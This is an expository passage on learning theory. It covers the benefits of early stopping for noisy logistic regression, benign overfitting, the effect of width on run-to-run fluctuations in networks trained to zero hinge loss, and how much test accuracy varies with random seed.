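In a diagonal network, the stopping time determines which of several separating classifiers training produces. When the training labels are noisy, the best time to stop may be before the classifier separates the training data. Jingfeng Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, showed this for ordinary logistic regression with more dimensions than examples.

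Their inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. After a rotation of the axes, the coordinates are independent, with variances $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$ and a finite total variance $V$. A fixed vector $w^*$ sets the label probabilities:

$$\Pr(y = +1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^* \cdot x}}.$$

Even $w^*$ is wrong whenever the less likely label occurs, and no classifier has a lower error rate.

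The training data are still separable. If $d \ge n$ and every variance is positive, the $n$ inputs are linearly independent with probability 1, so the equations $w \cdot x_i = y_i$ have a solution for any labels, even random ones. Every run starts at $w = 0$ and uses the whole dataset at each step, so the only randomness is in the training set.

### Risk, error and calibration

The logistic risk $L(w)$ is the expected logistic loss on a new example, and the error rate $E(w)$ is the probability of misclassifying one. In this model $w^*$ minimises both. The excess risk is $L(w) - L(w^*)$, and the excess error is $E(w) - E(w^*)$. The calibration error compares the predicted probability $p_w(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$ with the true one:

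$$C(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(p_w(x) - \Pr(y = +1 \mid x)\big)^2\right].$$

This is stricter than requiring predictions to match observed frequencies. With $w = 0$, the model predicts 50% for every input, which matches the overall frequency of each label, but $C(0)$ is positive because the true probability varies from input to input.

A low excess risk guarantees the other two:

$$E(w) - E(w^*) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C(w)} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{L(w) - L(w^*)}.$$

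The converse fails, because the error rate does not depend on the length of $w$.

In their simulation, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues used $d = 2000$, $n = 1000$ and $\sigma_i^2 = 1/i^2$, with the first 100 entries of $w^*$ set to 1 and the rest to 0. These settings imply that $w^*$ itself misclassifies about 29% of new inputs, so a classifier that fits all 1,000 training labels has to fit roughly 290 that disagree with the best possible predictions. The excess risk and excess error were both small at a well-chosen stopping time but grew once gradient descent started to interpolate.

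### Why a short run stays near a good solution

The proof compares the run with a fixed vector $u$. Let $\hat L$ be the average loss on the training set. It is convex, and for a small enough step size $\eta$ it falls at every step. Expanding the square and using these two facts gives

$$\|w_{k+1} - u\|^2 \;\le\; \|w_k - u\|^2 + 2\eta\left(\hat L(u) - \hat L(w_{k+1})\right).$$

So as long as the training loss is still above $\hat L(u)$, every step brings the weights closer to $u$, or at least no further away. This holds for every such $u$ at once. Adding up $t$ steps from $w_0 = 0$ gives the key lemma:

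$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + \hat L(w_t) \;\le\; \hat L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}.$$

If gradient descent stops at the first step where the training loss is no higher than $\hat L(u)$, the final weights fit the training data at least as well as $u$ does, and their length is at most $2\|u\| + 1$. One step earlier, the weights were no farther from $u$ than at the start, when the distance was $\|u\|$, so their length was at most $2\|u\|$. With the step sizes in the theorem, the last step adds at most 1.

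The length matters because short weight vectors cannot overfit much. Over all $w$ with $\|w\| \le W$, the training loss and the true risk differ by at most about $W\sqrt{V/n}$, ignoring logarithms. If $u = w^*$, then

$$L(w_t) \;\approx\; \hat L(w_t) \;\le\; \hat L(w^*) \;\approx\; L(w^*),$$

where each approximation costs at most that much. A vector $u$ that interpolates the noisy labels also satisfies the lemma, but it may be so long that the bound is useless.

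In the simulation, the average training loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ at $w = 0$, and $L(w^*)$ is about 0.56. With $u = w^*$, the rule therefore ends the run when the training loss has fallen only to about 0.56, far above the thresholds in earlier sections, such as $10^{-2}$ or $10^{-6}$.

### What early stopping guarantees

The vector $w^*$ may itself be long, or even infinitely long if there are infinitely many coordinates. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues therefore also use a shortened version $u_k$, which keeps the $k$ coordinates that contribute most to the variance of $w^* \cdot x$. Let $R_k$ be the variance contributed by the others. Stopping at the training loss of $u_k$ gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

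$$L(w_t) - L(w^*) \;\le\; C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\, V\|u_k\|^2)\,\ln^2(n/\delta)}{n}} + R_k\right)$$

for a constant $C$. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both terms tend to zero whenever $w^* \cdot x$ has finite variance. Early stopping then brings the excess risk, the excess error and the calibration error to zero in every problem of this kind, whatever the dimension.

When $\|w^*\|$ is finite, stopping at the training loss of $w^*$ itself gives a faster rate. Up to logarithms, the bound is proportional to

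$$\|w^*\|\left(\frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{n}} + \frac{\sqrt V}{n}\right)$$

for any $k$. With $\sigma_i^2 = 1/i^2$, the best choice is $k \approx n^{1/3}$, and the excess risk falls like $n^{-2/3}$. The earlier bound gives at best $n^{-1/2}$.

These results concern rates and explain little about the simulation's numbers. For the simulation, the first bound is about 0.21 at the best $k$, even with $C$ set to 1 and the logarithm dropped, which is larger than the excess risk of 0.13 at $w = 0$.

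Another weakness is that nobody can apply the stopping rule as stated, because it requires the training loss of $w^*$ or $u_k$. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues present the theorems as guarantees for an optimally tuned stopping time. The rule depends on the true weights only through one number, so tuning the stopping time on held-out data is a natural substitute, but the theorems don't cover it.

### What goes wrong at convergence

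If gradient descent never stops, the weights grow without bound along the maximum-margin direction, as they do for any separable dataset. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the logistic risk then tends to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant.

With noisy labels, every direction misclassifies some new examples. The loss on those examples grows with the weights, as does validation loss. The predicted probabilities tend to 0 or 1, even though the true probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1.

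In the simulated problem, the calibration error would tend to about 0.10 even if the limit direction were exactly that of $w^*$. At that level, the predicted probability is typically off by 32 percentage points. The calibration error at $w = 0$ is 0.06, so the model is better calibrated before training than it would be if training continued indefinitely.

Shrinking the final weights would undo much of this damage but would not change their direction. The direction determines the error rate, so any effect on the error rate is more serious.

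### Zero training error is already too late

Suppose only $k$ coordinates affect the labels, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. We rescale every coordinate to variance 1 and split the rescaled weights into $a$, on the $k$ informative coordinates, and $b$, on the others.

Because the labels are noisy, every choice of $a$ gets a fixed fraction of the training examples clearly wrong, with margins below $-0.4\|a\|$. An interpolating classifier has to make up the difference on these examples using $b$. On the uninformative coordinates, the training inputs have length about $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal when $d$ is much larger than $n$. Raising the margin of $N$ such inputs by $m$ then takes a vector of length about $m\sqrt{N/d}$. Since $N$ is proportional to $n$,

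$$\frac{\|b\|^2}{\|a\|^2} \;\ge\; c\,\frac{n}{d}.$$

On new inputs, $b$ contributes only noise. It tilts the rescaled weights away from the best direction by an angle $\theta$, with $\theta^2$ at least of order $n/d$. The excess error is at least proportional to $1 - \cos\theta$, or about $\theta^2/2$. This bound is quadratic in $\theta$ because a small tilt changes predictions only near the boundary, where the two labels are nearly equally likely. So every interpolating classifier has an excess error of at least order $n/d$.

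The theorem in Wu, Bartlett and colleagues concerns dimensions $d$ of order $n \ln n$ and gives a larger lower bound on the excess error, of order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Reaching an excess error of $\varepsilon$ would then take on the order of $e^{c/\varepsilon^2}$ examples. However, the last step of the proof seems to overstate the bound, because it puts $1 - \cos\theta$ at order $\sqrt{n/d}$, while the inequality before it supports only $n/d$, which is $1/\ln n$ here. The smaller rate also appears to be right for the best interpolating classifier, since adding just enough of $b$ to the rescaled $w^*$ to fit the wrong labels gives an excess error of that order. At this rate, the number of examples needed is still exponential, but in $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

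Both rates are very slow. Increasing $n$ from a thousand to a million halves $1/\ln n$ and reduces $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ by 29%. An early-stopped run whose excess risk falls like $n^{-2/3}$ has an error bound of order $n^{-1/3}$, which falls tenfold over the same range. "Exponentially many examples" refers to a family of problems in which $d$ grows with $n$. At a fixed $d$, enough noisy examples would make the data inseparable, so no interpolating classifier would exist.

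The lower bound covers every weight vector with positive margins on all the training examples, including the maximum-margin direction and the first iterate with zero training error. In these problems, stopping as soon as the training error reaches zero is therefore too late. A good stopping point misclassifies many training examples, as $w^*$ does. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that the maximum-margin direction does even worse than the bound shows, with an excess error that does not shrink at all, especially when the variances fall off quickly.

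### The same result for flipped labels

In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) extended the comparison to a different data model. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, centred at $\mu$ or $-\mu$, and each label is flipped with probability $p < 1/2$. The logistic model is wrong here, because far from the boundary the true probability of the more likely label levels off at $1 - p$ instead of approaching 1. The best classifier is still linear, with weights proportional to $w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

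They stop at the first step where $\|w_t\| \ge 4\|w^*\|$. If the variances fall like $i^{-2a}$ with $a > 1/2$, the excess error is then of order

$$n^{-2a/(2a+1)},$$

and if they fall exponentially it is of order $\log n / n$. Buna and colleagues also proved that no method of any kind can beat these rates for every $\mu$, so early stopping is optimal here up to constants.

For variances like $1/i^2$ the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, the square of the error rate from the earlier theorem. The improvement comes from a sharper bound on the excess error in terms of the excess risk. The general inequality bounds the excess error by the square root of the excess risk, but Buna and colleagues showed that near the best linear classifier the excess error is at most proportional to the excess risk.

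Their lower bound for interpolating classifiers is of order $(1-2p)\,n/d$ when $d$ is much larger than $n$. It does not assume that only a few coordinates matter, and at $d \approx n \log n$ it gives $1/\log n$. In simulations with $n = 972$, $d = 3888$ and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error first fell and then rose as training approached interpolation, for both kinds of variance decay.

### Early stopping and an $\ell_2$ penalty

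The usual way to keep weights short is to add a penalty to the loss. Let $u_\lambda$ minimise $\hat L(u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2$, and match the penalty to the training time by setting $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. At the minimum, $\nabla \hat L(u_\lambda) = -u_\lambda/(\eta t)$. Putting $u = u_\lambda$ into the key lemma and using convexity once more gives

$$\tfrac12\|w_t - u_\lambda\|^2 - \tfrac12\|u_\lambda\|^2 \;\le\; \eta t\left(\hat L(u_\lambda) - \hat L(w_t)\right) \;\le\; -\,u_\lambda \cdot (u_\lambda - w_t),$$

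which rearranges to

$$\|w_t - u_\lambda\| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\|w_t\|.$$

The penalised solution $u_\lambda$ therefore lies in a ball around $w_t$ that excludes the origin. The angle between $w_t$ and $u_\lambda$ is at most 45 degrees, and $\|w_t\|$ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times $\|u_\lambda\|$. These bounds hold for every $t$ and every smooth convex loss.

This guarantee is loose, because two classifiers 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of all inputs if the inputs point in uniformly random directions. Least squares allows a much tighter comparison. According to *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025), Ali and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient flow stopped at time $T$ has at most 1.69 times the risk of the penalised solution with $\lambda = 1/T$.

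On separable data, both paths approach the maximum-margin direction, so the angle between them tends to zero. This does not guarantee that the distance between them does too, since both vectors grow without bound. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with a suitable $\lambda$ at each $t$, the distance also tends to zero if the support vectors with positive coefficients span all the training inputs.

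When that condition fails, the paths can drift apart. Their counterexample has the inputs $(\gamma, 0)$ and $(\gamma, \gamma_2)$, both labelled $+1$, with $0 < \gamma_2 < \gamma < 1$. It has the same kind of tie as the earlier dataset $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where the second example lies on the margin but has coefficient zero. On that earlier dataset, with exponential loss and $\lambda$ chosen so that the first weights agree, the second weights are as follows:

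| First weight | Second weight, gradient flow | Second weight, penalty | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.63 | 3.0° |
| 100 | 4.57 | 3.36 | 0.7° |

The penalty shrinks the second weight in proportion to its size, while gradient flow does not. The resulting gap in that weight grows without bound, but only like the logarithm of the logarithm of the first weight. It barely affects predicted classes, because the angle between the two weight vectors keeps decreasing.

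### Stopping rules that do not need the true weights

In practice people usually keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue that this criterion mixes two errors. Calibration error is the part of the expected loss that remapping the model's outputs could remove, and refinement error is the part that remains after the best possible remapping. (They call a model calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so $w = 0$ would count as calibrated when the classes are balanced.) The two errors usually reach their minima at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss usually minimizes neither.

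Their remedy is to fit a single scaling factor for the outputs on the validation set after every epoch. The user keeps the epoch with the lowest validation loss after rescaling, along with its factor. They proved that, for Gaussian classes and a linear classifier that does better than chance, the right factor removes the calibration error entirely and leaves the refinement error unchanged. The remaining error depends only on how well the weights align with the best direction, so the growing length of the weights no longer affects the choice of epoch.

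Berta and colleagues tested the rule on three image datasets with two network architectures, training each ten times. The rule gave a lower test loss than stopping on the plain validation loss and rescaling afterwards. Stopping on validation accuracy, which is close to Soudry and colleagues' advice to watch the error, did this less consistently. On tables of mixed numerical and categorical data, stopping on accuracy often led to a poor loss even after rescaling. The rule helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were noisier.

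They also calculated the gain for logistic regression in high dimensions, varying an $\ell_2$ penalty instead of the stopping time, where a stronger penalty corresponds to stopping earlier. The gain was 2% of the loss in one example and up to 25% in others. When most coordinates were equally informative, the calibration error reached its minimum at a stronger penalty than the refinement error did. When only a few coordinates were informative, the order was reversed.

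*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) gives a stopping rule that needs no validation set. The rule adds a penalty $\lambda s^2$, where $s$ is the length of the path the weights have travelled. Gradient flow then follows the same path as it would without the penalty, but stops when $\|\nabla \hat L\| = 2\lambda s$. The user still has to choose $\lambda$, and a good value presumably depends on how noisy the labels are.

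None of these rules has a guarantee like those for the ideal stopping time. Buna and colleagues note that the theory of stopping rules based on data is best developed for regression, where training and testing use the same loss. In classification, training minimises the logistic loss, but the user may care about the error rate.

### When fitting noise is harmless

The lower bound $n/d$ is small when the dimension $d$ is far larger than the number of examples $n$, so it does not rule out interpolating classifiers that generalize well. Benign overfitting occurs when a classifier fits every noisy training label and its test error still approaches the best possible value.

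Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, proved that the maximum-margin classifier can fit flipped training labels and still classify new inputs well, in a wide range of models where the inputs form two clusters. The main requirement is that the random parts of different training inputs are nearly orthogonal. The classifier can then fit a flipped label with a small adjustment along a direction specific to that example, and new inputs have almost no component in that direction. Earlier proofs for noisy labels also required light-tailed inputs, inputs of roughly equal length, and a weak signal. This paper removed all three restrictions.

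Near-orthogonality requires many coordinates with similar variances. Hashimoto and colleagues measure this by

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}},$$

which equals $\sqrt d$ when all the variances are equal. For 2,000 equal variances it is about 45. For the variances $1/i^2$ in the simulation by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, it is 1.6. Despite its 2,000 dimensions, that dataset behaves in this respect like one with two or three, so it is no surprise that fitting noise did harm there.

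Benign overfitting concerns only the predicted classes. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped and gradient descent runs forever, converging to the maximum-margin direction. The predicted probabilities then approach 0 or 1 even though each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the logistic risk diverges even when overfitting is benign.

Neural networks show the same range of behaviour at zero hinge loss, where a run ends by itself. George, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, studied networks with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and small initial weights. Each input has length 1 and combines a shared signal direction, which determines the true label, with a random direction of its own. The signal accounts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the squared length. Of the $2n$ training labels, $2k$ are flipped, but the test labels are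 clean. Up to constants, the outcome depends on $\gamma$ as follows:

| Signal strength $\gamma$ | Training loss at the end | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1/\sqrt{nd}$ | Zero on every example | At least 1/8 |
| From $\sqrt{\log n/d}$ to $1/n$ | Zero on every example | At most $e^{-cd\gamma^2}$ |
| From $1/n$ to $1/k$ | Zero on correct labels, 1 on each flipped label | At most $e^{-cd\gamma^2}$ |

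A rough estimate explains the boundaries. The training examples together push the output on a flipped example towards its true label by an amount proportional to $n\gamma$, and the example's own random direction pushes it towards the flipped label by an amount of order 1. The network can therefore fit the flipped label only if $\gamma$ is below about $1/n$. On a new input, the signal again contributes about $n\gamma$, while chance overlaps with the training examples' $n$ random directions contribute about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The signal is larger if $\gamma$ is above about $1/\sqrt{nd}$.

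If we ignore constants and take $n = 100$ and $d = 10^6$, fitting the flipped labels is harmful when $\gamma$ is below 0.0001 and harmless when it is between about 0.002 and 0.01. The theorems don't cover the values in between, but George and colleagues cite results for the logistic loss that suggest the harmless range extends down to roughly $1/\sqrt{nd}$. In the harmful range, a perfect classifier exists because the sign of the signal gives the true label, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

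Above $1/n$, training stops before it reaches zero training error. Every hidden unit ends up inactive on the flipped examples, so their output is 0, their hinge loss is 1 and their gradient is zero. Training therefore leaves the noisy labels unfitted without anyone choosing a stopping time. The proofs require nearly orthogonal noise, which takes a dimension of order $n^2 \log n$ or more in the harmless case. George and colleagues describe the restrictive data model as their main limitation.

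The case for early stopping also depends on the noise. Several earlier papers bound the risk of early-stopped gradient descent when one weight vector separates the whole population, but Wu, Bartlett and colleagues point out that those results show no benefit from stopping. The argument against interpolation doesn't apply in this setting, because the true weights already classify every training example correctly without using uninformative coordinates. With few examples, though, the limit direction may still misclassify some new inputs, and then the logistic risk diverges as it does with noisy labels.

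## Wide networks trained to zero hinge loss

In the convolutional linear classifier, every seed moved toward the same limit, and runs differed in how close they got before the hinge loss reached zero. A wide non-linear network can have many limits, but training still stops when the hinge loss reaches zero. Geiger and colleagues trained networks of many widths to zero loss, using many seeds for each width, and measured how far apart the runs finished. The differences between runs shrank as the networks got wider, and they accounted for most of the extra test error of the narrower networks.

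### Twenty runs at each width

The main task was to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using each image's projections onto the first ten principal components (the directions in which the images vary most). Each network had five hidden ReLU layers of equal width, and the width ranged across networks from about a dozen units to more than 1,200. Each network trained on 10,000 images, and the test set had 50,000. The loss was the squared hinge, the average of $\tfrac12\max(0, 1 - y f(x))^2$.

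Each run stopped as soon as this loss reached zero, or after two million steps. The 20 runs at each width differed only in their initial weights, because every step used the whole training set.

Test error was highest for the smallest networks that could reach zero loss, and it fell slowly as width grew. A curve fitted to the results gives an error of 6.6% at 100,000 weights and 5.9% at a million, and approaches 5.4% as network size goes to infinity. When Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of the 20 runs and classified by the sign of the average, the error was nearly the same at every width large enough to reach zero loss.

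### Why fluctuations raise the test error

Let $\bar f$ be the average output over all possible initial weights. The fluctuation of a run is $\delta f = f - \bar f$. In regression with target $f^*$ and squared error, its cost is exact:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f - f^*\|^2 = \|\bar f - f^*\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta f\|^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because the fluctuation $\delta f$ averages to zero, so a typical run's error exceeds the average function's by the mean square of $\delta f$.

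Classification needs an argument about the decision boundary. Take a point on the boundary of $\bar f$, and let $s$ be the distance from it along the perpendicular, positive on the side that $\bar f$ labels $+1$. Let $\rho$ be the density of inputs there, and $p(s)$ the probability that the true label is $+1$. A run with its boundary at $s = \delta$ assigns different labels to the inputs between 0 and $\delta$, which changes its error by

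$$\int_0^\delta \rho\,\big(2p(s) - 1\big)\,ds \;\approx\; \rho\left[\big(2p(0) - 1\big)\,\delta + p'(0)\,\delta^2\right].$$

The displacement $\delta$ is roughly $-\delta f$ divided by the slope of $\bar f$ at the boundary. The linear term averages out over runs, except for a remainder quadratic in $\delta f$. If $\bar f$ has a nearly optimal boundary, then $p(0)$ is close to $\tfrac12$ and the quadratic term dominates, so the excess error is positive and proportional to the mean square of $\delta f$.

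This assumes the label probabilities change smoothly. If the labels switched abruptly at the boundary of $\bar f$, the excess error would grow like $|\delta|$ instead.

The measurements support the quadratic rule but don't determine the exponent precisely. When Geiger and colleagues fitted the exponent, they got 2.5. In a cleaner test, they kept the width at 60 units and varied the number $K$ of runs they averaged. Averaging divides the mean square fluctuation by $K$, and the excess error fell like $1/K$, as the rule predicts.

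### Why wider networks vary less

The explanation uses the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x'), \qquad \frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \Theta(x, x_i)\, \ell_i'.$$

Here $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output. In an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime, $\Theta$ is the same for every seed and stays fixed during training.

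At a finite width $h$, the kernel is a sum of random contributions from the units, so by the central limit theorem it varies between seeds by order $1/\sqrt h$. Training changes it by only about $1/h$. The larger variation between seeds carries over to the outputs, so their variance and the excess test error both fall like $1/h$. Geiger and colleagues derived this for squared loss, argued that hinge loss should give similar results, and found the predicted decay in their networks. The initial random outputs also differ between seeds at any width, but with 10,000 training examples, training removed most of that difference.

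By this account, averaging 20 networks of width $h$ should reduce fluctuations as much as training one network of width $20h$. The number of weights grows as $h^2$, so the single wide network has about 20 times as many weights as the 20 narrow ones together.

Their convolutional networks show where this account falls short. These had three convolutional layers with 2 to 2,048 channels and were trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes with the ordinary hinge loss. Single networks reached their best average accuracy, 77.5%, at 1,280 channels. Those with 40 to 64 channels averaged only 67% to 72%, but averaging the outputs of 20 networks with 64 channels gave 80.7%.

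Since $20 \times 64 = 1{,}280$, the $1/h$ rule predicts a tie. Fluctuations near the fitting threshold should, if anything, be larger than the rule predicts, so the extra three points must come from $\bar f$ being better at 64 channels than at 1,280.

### The peak where the data only just fit

Let $N^*$ be the smallest number of weights with which a network can reach zero loss. Suppose we scale the outputs of a network with $N$ weights to a typical size of 1. If $N$ is slightly above $N^*$, the network can separate the training data only by a small margin, roughly proportional to $N - N^*$. Zero hinge loss requires a margin of 1, so the outputs must grow to about $1/(N - N^*)$.

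The measured output sizes followed this pattern, and the growth near the threshold became sharper with longer training. Because outputs grow only logarithmically under cross-entropy, Geiger and colleagues expect the pattern to be less sharp at realistic stopping times.

Large outputs alone cannot explain the peak in test error, because multiplying all outputs by the same positive number leaves the boundary unchanged. The boundary must also differ between runs. The variance over runs peaked near $N^*$, but this does not show that the boundary differed, because the variance would also peak there if the runs differed only in scale.

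### Kernel and rich regimes, before and after averaging

To separate width from regime, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained

$$F(x) = \alpha\left[f(x; w) - f(x; w_0)\right],$$

where $w_0$ is the initial weight vector. Like a large initial scale in a diagonal network, a large $\alpha$ keeps the network in the kernel regime, and a small one puts it in the rich regime. The boundary between the regimes was at $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt h$.

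Most experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers, a smoothed hinge loss and small steps that approximate gradient flow. Training stopped once every example had a margin of at least 1. Across 10 to 20 runs per setting, the output variance fell like $1/h$ in both regimes, though in the kernel regime this was clear only with a smaller training set of 1,000 images. Within each regime, the test error of the averaged network hardly depended on width.

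Averaging did not remove the difference between the regimes. The better regime depended on the architecture and the data, in two-class tasks with 10,000 training images:

| Network | Dataset | Regime with lower test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST letters, CIFAR-10 | Kernel |
| Fully connected | MNIST, ten principal components | Rich, by a small amount |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Rich |
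| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear |

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network did better in the rich regime both before and after averaging. On Fashion-MNIST, wide fully connected networks did better in the kernel regime, again both before and after averaging. Fluctuations therefore explain the effect of width within a regime, but the gap between regimes comes from the average function.

This also explains the surprising result at 64 channels. If $\alpha$ stays fixed as the width grows, $\alpha\sqrt h$ increases and the network moves from the rich regime towards the kernel regime. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this shift makes $\bar f$ worse.

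### Hinge loss and early-stopped cross-entropy

Most practitioners train with cross-entropy, so these results matter more if the two losses behave alike. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) compared the losses directly in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*. They trained one set of networks to exactly zero hinge loss. They trained the other with cross-entropy and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation error.

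They compared how the test error, the total change in the weights and the training time depend on the number of training examples $n$ and on the gradient noise, measured by the step size divided by the batch size. The exponents agreed between the two losses. For example, the training time was proportional to the noise times about $n^{1.3}$ with both losses.

Sclocchi and colleagues conclude that their hinge results are relevant to practical classification. Their evidence comes from one fully connected network trained on MNIST in the kernel regime. They estimated the exponents by rescaling curves until they overlapped, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. The comparison supports using hinge runs to study how these quantities scale, at least in that setting, but it does not show that the two procedures give the same classifier, calibration or seed variance.

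The best cross-entropy checkpoint also came before zero training error, because the network overfitted somewhat late in training, whereas the hinge run ends only after every training example is classified correctly with a margin. The difference between these stopping points could be large when labels are noisy.

### Accuracy varies little between seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained three ImageNet classifiers with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points, and the best and worst seeds were 0.4 to 0.5 points apart. All runs of a given model started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, so training from scratch might give a larger spread. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.20 points across 500 networks trained from scratch, and the best and worst of 10,000 seeds with shorter training were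 1.82 points apart.

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan tested this by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set in half. Among 60,000 runs of 64 epochs each, the quarter that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

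Jordan also estimated how much the error rate would vary on an unlimited supply of test images. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of runs that misclassify test image $i$, and let $M$ be the number of test images. If the runs made independent errors on different images, the variance of the test error would be

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^M q_i(1 - q_i).$$

Only variance beyond what independent errors would produce indicates a real difference in quality. At 64 epochs, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The difference in variance implies a standard deviation in real quality of about 0.033 points. For ImageNet networks trained from scratch, the estimate was 0.034.

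Equally accurate networks can still disagree on individual inputs. Jordan restates a theorem of Jiang and colleagues about calibrated training procedures, meaning those for which, among the inputs that a fraction $q$ of runs assign to a class, a fraction $q$ belong to it. The theorem states that two runs of such a procedure disagree, on average, as often as one run is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that this calibration holds approximately in practice. Jordan's runs had an average accuracy of 94.42%, so by the theorem two runs would disagree on about 5.6% of images.

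This fits the results on width. Geiger and colleagues found that test error varied little between runs, even though averaging the runs' outputs lowered the error. Fluctuations raise each run's test error by a similar amount, but the extra errors occur on different inputs.

### Other properties vary more

Accuracy that varies little from run to run on familiar data can vary more on other tests. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings instead of photographs, Jordan estimated a real standard deviation of 0.257 points, over seven times the ImageNet figure. Fine-tuning can be even less stable. Over 1,000 runs on a small language task, the estimate was 0.21 points for the language model BERT-base and 2.08 points for BERT-large.

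Certified robustness varies the most between seeds. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao allowed changes of up to 0.007 per pixel and certified an average of 54.3% of 100 MNIST test images. Across their ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.9 points for certified robustness and 0.057 points for accuracy. On images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation in certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the perturbation size.

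The choice of images does not explain the variation on MNIST. Independent errors on 100 images would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and the scores on the two halves of the images had a correlation of at least 0.966. On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31, so a seed's high score there is a much weaker predictor of its performance on new data.

Two features of the experiment make the contrast with accuracy look larger. First, each run stopped when its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold (99.4% on MNIST), so the accuracies stay close together even though runs with different seeds can stop at different times. Second, the average certified share falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as the allowed change per pixel rises from 0.006 to 0.008. This drop is so steep that a difference of roughly 14% in the perturbation each network tolerates can produce a standard deviation of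 29 points.

### Initial weights and data order

Geiger and colleagues used all the data at each step in their MNIST runs, so those runs isolate the effect of the initial weights. Picard's ImageNet runs shared nearly all their initial weights, so the differences between them mostly reflect the data order.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge and colleagues gave the two sources separate seeds while fine-tuning BERT. Varying either one alone produced a similar standard deviation in validation performance, slightly below the standard deviation over all runs. If the two sources had equal, independent and additive effects, each alone would produce about 71% of the total standard deviation. The higher observed values suggest that either source can produce most of the variation by itself.

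Other studies disagree about whether the initial weights or the data order matters more. Jordan cites two that attribute more of the changes in predictions to the initial weights, though one found this only for step sizes below the optimum, and a third that attributes more to the data order. The extreme sensitivity of training to its starting point may explain the disagreement. Jordan confirmed that a single-bit change can produce the full variation in predictions, although the result depended on the length of training. Fixing the initial weights may therefore remove little variance if the data order still differs.

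Starting a linear classifier at zero isolates the effect of data order. Sclocchi and colleagues trained such a classifier on the hinge loss, with labels that depend only on the sign of the first coordinate. When the gradient noise was large, the weights on the irrelevant coordinates grew in proportion to it, and the first weight had to grow in the same proportion to fit the examples nearest the boundary. More noise therefore made training longer without changing the final angle between the weights and the correct direction. That angle shrinks as the training set grows. If the density of examples at distance $r$ from the boundary is proportional to $r^{1.5}$, an estimate they cite for two-class CIFAR-10, ten times as much data reduces the angle by a factor of about 2.5.

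### Varying the stopping time and the seed together

Picard tracked the validation accuracy of 500 CIFAR-10 runs during training. The spread between runs narrowed until the average accuracy levelled off at about epoch 25, and then stayed constant. Picard took this as a sign that longer training would not reduce the variation.

Jordan's analysis suggests another interpretation. With two classes and the same calibration property, the finite test set alone contributes a variance of about half the error rate divided by the number of test images. An error rate of 9.3% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points, close to the 0.20 that Picard measured. The formula is only a rough guide for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but variation from the finite test set could have hidden a continued decrease in the real differences between seeds.

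In Jordan's own runs, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.52 points after 4 epochs of training and 0.033 after 64. These were separate runs, and each lowered its step size to zero by its final epoch, so the comparison mixes the effect of stopping earlier with that of a different step-size schedule.

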